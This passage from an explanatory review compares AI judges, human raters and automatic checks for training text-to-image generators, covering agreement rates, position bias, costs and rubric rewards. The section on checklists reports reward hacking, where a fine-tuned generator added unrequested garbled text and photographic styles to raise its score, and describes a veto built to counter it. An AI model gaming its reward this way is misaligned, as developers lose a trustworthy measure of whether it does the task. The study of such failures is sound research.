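VP-Score came second, though its lead over PickScore is too small to be meaningful. HPSv2 and PickScore each had an advantage on the test set from the same source as their training data, while VP-Score did not. VP-Score shares ImageReward's design but was trained on almost nine times as many pairs, so comparing the two doesn't show that GPT-4 Vision's labels are better per pair.

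GPT-4 Vision matched human labels on roughly 70% of pairs. That is higher than the agreement between human annotators on ImageReward's data (65.3%) but lower than on HPDv2 (78.1%). Its labels were more accurate when it scored each image separately than when it chose the better of two.

An AI judge can also rate harmlessness, which gets little attention in other datasets. Wu, Huang and Wei fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several reward models and gave each version prompts likely to produce unsafe images. A detector flagged 4.4% of the images after training with VP-Score and 21.1% after training with HPSv2. When they removed the harmlessness scores from VP-Score's labels, its share rose to 20.2%.

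They put the labelling time at about 15 days, but their other figures imply about 36. Each request covered one of four aspects for a prompt's four images, so 179,000 prompts needed about 716,000 requests, and their two accounts together allowed 20,000 a day. Even 36 days is less than ImageReward's annotators needed for a twentieth as many prompts.

### Newer judges and human votes

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the Arena researchers incidentally tested two of the strongest AI judges of 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, against ordinary users. The judges compared two generators with fine-tuned versions of those generators. Visitors to Arena's website then voted on the same generators without knowing which was which. The last column converts the published ratings into expected win rates.

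| Generator | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Arena visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned FLUX.2 | 66.0% | 57.2% | about 60% |
| Fine-tuned Ideogram 4 | 55.3% | 62.3% | about 53% |

Both judges correctly preferred the fine-tuned versions, but neither was reliable about the size of the improvement. Gemini probably overstated it for FLUX.2, and GPT-5.4 clearly did for Ideogram 4. (The table assumes that the versions on the website were those trained with Arena's own reward model. The margins on the visitors' figures are about ±3 and ±2 points.)

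Overlap between training and test data can also inflate judges' scores on public tests. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained on a dataset that overlaps with one such test scored 80% on the shared pairs, while models that had never seen those pairs scored 60% to 64%. The lead disappeared on the remaining pairs.

AI judges can agree much less with human raters when the raters are specialists. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) hired ten professional graphic designers with 4 to 10 years of experience. The designers, in two panels of five, compared posters, logos and other designs from four current generators on nine criteria. Six open-weight (publicly downloadable) vision-language models with up to about 32 billion parameters then judged the same pairs. They matched the designers' majority choice on 50.9% to 53.9% of pairs and HPSv2.1 matched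 it on 54.3%, while guessing would match it on 50%.

Zhu and colleagues compare these results with the 74.1% rate at which one designer matches the panel's majority. That figure is too high a benchmark because each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people voting at random would score about 69%. The published split of votes (17.3% of pairs unanimous, 36.1% four to one and 46.6% three to two) implies that two designers agree on only 57.6% of pairs, and that one designer matches the majority of the other four on about 60%, if a tie counts as half. The judges therefore fall 6 to 9 points short of one more designer, rather than the 20 points suggested by the 74.1% figure.

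### Position bias and ties

Much of the judges' poor performance in this test came from position bias, a tendency to choose the image in a certain position regardless of what it shows. Each model judged every pair twice, with the image order swapped the second time. Depending on the model, the judge chose the same position both times, and so contradicted itself, on 44% to 87% of pairs.

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, gave contradictory answers on 67.9% of pairs, which count as half right. On the rest it matched the designers about 62% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 53.9%. Discarding the contradictory answers would make the labels more accurate, but a team would then need about 312,000 pairs and 623,000 requests to get 100,000 labels. The 32-billion-parameter version gave contradictory answers less often (46.3%) but was no more accurate overall.

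By contrast, *When the Judge Acts* (2026), an audit of image selection for culturally specific prompts, found almost no position bias in an 8-billion-parameter judge. Judges may rely on position mainly when they can't tell which image is better. If so, the amount of bias depends on the task as well as the model. In the same audit, a smaller judge's decisions were better when they stayed the same after the image order was swapped. Agreement with a weaker judge that had the same position bias was not a useful check.

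Ties cause another kind of error. In *MJ-Bench* (2024), an early test of AI judges, Gemini Ultra was right on 13.1% of safety pairs when ties counted as errors and on 95.1% when they were excluded, so it must have called most pairs ties. Recent judges rarely call ties. For *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three AI judges decided which of two images gave stronger evidence of a particular value, or whether they were about the same. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, while most judges did so for only 5. On the 30 pairs where people chose an image, the judges chose the same one 22 times.

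A reward model trained on labels like these would learn firm preferences between images that people consider equal. A generator could then raise its score by making changes that nobody cares about.

### What an AI label costs

None of these studies gives a price per AI label, but it can be roughly estimated. Comparing two images takes about 2,500 tokens, or half a cent at an assumed $2 per million tokens. Judging the pair in both orders doubles that to one cent. A person who takes 10 seconds per comparison costs about 4 cents at $15 an hour, but 0.8 cents at the wage HPSv2's annotators earned.

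The designers cost far more. They earned about $90 an hour and worked about 145 hours in total for 21,600 judgments, or 60 cents per judgment. AI judges therefore save little compared with the cheapest human raters. They would save the most by replacing specialists, but the evidence that AI judges are accurate is weakest for specialist work.

### Pairs whose order is known in advance

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, avoid having to judge which image is better by making one of them wrong on purpose:

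1. GPT-5 writes a prompt that puts several objects in stated positions. In one example, a frying pan sits on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right.
2. GPT-5 changes one or more of the positions, here by swapping the pan and the kettle.
3. One generator makes an image from each prompt.
4. The reward model receives both images with the correct prompt and learns to score the first one higher.

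Both images come from the same generator, so they have a similar style and finish. The reward model therefore can't do well just by learning which picture is prettier. Su and colleagues tried to block the same shortcut by pairing one image with two captions.

The labels are right only if the generator drew what each prompt described, and generators often put things in the wrong place. People therefore checked the pairs and discarded any in which the first image did not match its prompt or the second did not show the intended change. The paper calls these checkers both experts and annotators, and the work requires attention more than special training.

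About 80,000 pairs passed. At 20 seconds each, checking those alone would take about 440 hours, so the method still needs a lot of human labour. Its advantage is that people answer a factual question, and they should disagree much less about that than about which image they prefer.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on the pairs and called the result SpatialScore. They tested it on another 365 pairs, made the same way and also checked by people. They gave the vision-language models each pair in both orders.

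| Scorer | Accuracy on 365 pairs |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 50.9% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 95.8% |

Three reward models trained on human preferences did no better than guessing. The best proprietary judges did very well, whereas open models did poorly on graphic design. SpatialScore beat Gemini by about three pairs, but it was trained on pairs of the same kind.

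The practical difference is cost. Tang and colleagues consider proprietary judges too expensive for fine-tuning, which requires a score for every new image. One of the training runs described below required scores for 2.3 million images. At 1,500 tokens per image and the same assumed price, scoring them with a proprietary judge would have cost about $7,000.

Fine-tuning the generator FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore raised its GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.78, with gains in counting as well as position. Its overall score on DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, rose from 82.9 to 85.0. A version trained on GenEval's own reward, which relies on an object detector, fell to 57.0 on DPG-Bench. GenEval's prompts are short and follow a template, and the detector makes mistakes when one object partly hides another.

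### Checks that a program can make

SpatialScore and the object detector are both neural networks, so a generator can learn to exploit their errors. Li and colleagues replaced the network with a fixed program, which limited them to very simple pictures. Their program places coloured circles, squares and triangles at random, lists true statements about the scene and turns some of them into a prompt. Since the prompt describes a scene that already exists, its requirements can't contradict one another.

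To check a generated image, the program finds the pixels that match each of eight colours, joins neighbouring pixels into regions and classifies each region by its outline. It can then test 46 kinds of requirement on number, colour, shape, position, size and contact. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, but during training it also gets partial credit. For "the red circles are to the left of the blue squares", the credit is

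$$q = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{\delta}{m}\right)\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is how far the circles' average position lies to the left of the squares', and $m$ is the required distance. If $m$ is 40 pixels and $\delta$ is 10 pixels, the credit is 0.25. The generator therefore gets a better score for placing the circles further left, even before they reach the required distance.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 96,000 of the easier tasks raised its accuracy on 10,000 test tasks from 2.8% to 28.3%. Training it on tasks as hard as the test tasks raised accuracy to 46.6%.

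The gains carried over to ordinary prompts. After training on the easier tasks, the GenEval score rose from 0.616 to 0.729, mainly because the generator got positions and counts right more often. The score for rendering written text rose from 0.476 to 0.587, even though the training tasks contained only shapes. However, the aesthetic score and HPSv2.1's score fell slightly. In one example, the trained generator drew a vase as a flat shape without shading.

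The method also did better in the human study. Three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images. Half the pairs tested training on shapes alone, and the other half tested adding shapes to GenEval2, an existing automatic reward. A tie counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Prompts about shapes | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on shapes, against the original generator | 93.3% | 71.6% |
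| Trained on GenEval2 and shapes, against GenEval2 alone | 89.2% | 58.6% |

The 58.6% figure is more relevant to a developer who already uses automatic rewards. Its margin of error is ±6 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. Most of the other prompts came from tests of counting, positions or lettering, where it is easy to see whether an image follows the prompt. The result may not hold for open-ended requests, where style matters more.

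Human ratings lose value as generators improve, but this kind of test is easy to update. GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9% of the original tasks, so Li and colleagues generated 720 harder ones. The best generator they tested on the new tasks, GPT-Image-2.5, solved 21.4%.

### Adding checklists to human preferences

The Arena researchers combined both kinds of reward in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their preference reward comes from a model trained on visitors' votes. The rubric rewards come from an AI judge's answers to lists of yes/no questions about each image.

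One rubric covers requested content. A Gemini model split 10,000 prompts into 182,000 questions, about 18 per prompt, and the reward is the share of questions that the judge answers with "yes". A second rubric covers unwanted content, such as extra objects in an image that should be minimalist, but it applies only to prompts that call for strict obedience. Adding flowers to an Impressionist country road is a reasonable artistic choice, so the system doesn't penalize it. On 400 prompts, an automatic classifier agreed with two of the researchers 89.5% of the time about which prompts were strict.

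To find signs of reward hacking, the team examined 205 failures of a generator trained with these three rewards. Two problems recurred. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made photographic images when the prompt asked for a drawing. The researchers then had the judge look for both problems and cancel the preference reward when it found one:

$$\bar{z} = z - v \cdot \max(z, 0)$$

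Here $z$ is the preference reward relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 if the judge finds a problem and 0 otherwise. If it finds one, a reward of 1.2 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.4 stays the same. Avoiding problems adds no reward of its own, so the generator can't raise its score just by satisfying the judge.

The researchers fine-tuned FLUX.2 with different combinations of rewards. The table shows how often each AI judge preferred the result to the original generator.

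| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Also unwanted content, on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Also unwanted content, on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with the veto for reward hacking | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

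The largest gain came from training on both human preference and requested content. Training on preference alone encouraged decoration and neglected parts of the prompt, while training on requested content alone washed out detail and lost some of the requested styles. The researchers keep the human component because it covers overall quality, composition and beauty, which the checklists don't measure well.

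The veto by itself had little effect on the overall win rate, but replacing it with a reward for avoiding the two problems lowered Gemini's figure from 63.5% to 52.6%. Most of the smaller differences in the table are within the margin of error, and each result comes from one training run. Nobody checked the questions about requested content for mistakes.

The experiment shows that checklists need a preference reward, but it does not show that the preference labels must come from people, because it did not test labels from an AI judge. VP-Score did well with labels from an AI judge, but on images from much older generators.

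### Inherited biases and expert audits

Critics often object that AI judges may repeat people's biases because they learned from text, pictures and ratings that people produced. GPT-4 Vision, for instance, preferred images made with stronger guidance, as Pick-a-Pic's users did. This shared preference may be an ordinary taste for vivid pictures, but a judge could learn a preference for attractive faces in the same way.

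Using several AI judges doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the three judges agreed with one another on 74% of pairs, while people agreed on only 54%. The best judge's kappa with the human majority was 0.30, but the judges' majority vote reached only 0.15. High agreement between judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Defenders of AI judges can reply that a small set of expert ratings is enough to calibrate and audit them, and there is some evidence for this. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on the designers' ratings, using features from a frozen vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The networks reached 61.1% accuracy, about the same as one more designer by the estimate above, while the ready-made judges and reward models reached at most 54.3%.

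Expert ratings can also correct an AI judge's average error. Suppose the judge picks a new generator in 66% of 10,000 comparisons. Designers rate a random 400 of these and pick the new generator in 58%, while the judge picks it in 65% of the same 400. The judge therefore overestimates the designers' preference for the new generator by 7 points, and the corrected result is 59%. If the judge and the designers disagree on 30% of pairs, the margin of error is about ±5 points. At 60 cents each, the 400 designer ratings cost $240.

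This correction works for comparing two generators, but it can't repair a reward during training because it doesn't identify which images the judge got wrong. The audit also has to be repeated when the generator changes, and it can't find a bias that the experts share. Detecting a bias towards attractive faces, for example, requires pairs of images that differ only in how attractive the face is.

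### Which qualities still need people

The number and position of objects are the easiest qualities to check automatically. A program can check them exactly for simple shapes, and the best AI judges are usually right about real objects. Text is also fairly easy, since software can read the letters and compare them with the prompt. When Li and colleagues trained a generator using only text accuracy as the reward, its text score rose from 0.476 to 0.962, but its HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.300 to 0.290.

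Correct text can still look bad, and the same goes for layout and colour. The designers' criteria separate what the prompt requires from how well the design works. The agreement rates here follow from the published rank correlations:

| Aspect | Does it match the prompt? | Is it good design? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 61% | 56% |
| Layout | 59% | 56% |
| Colour | 57% | 55% |

Different designers judged the two columns, using different prompts, so the gaps are only suggestive. But even professionals agreed only slightly more often than chance on what makes a good design. In such cases, a program has no correct answer to check against, and the only way to test an AI judge is to compare it with people's votes.

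Clinical plausibility is different because there is often a correct answer, but few people know it. Sun and colleagues still automated some of the work with relabelled cell images, and Wang and colleagues did so with checklists. In both studies, however, a specialist first had to define a plausible image or recognize an implausible one, and medical experts had to check the results.
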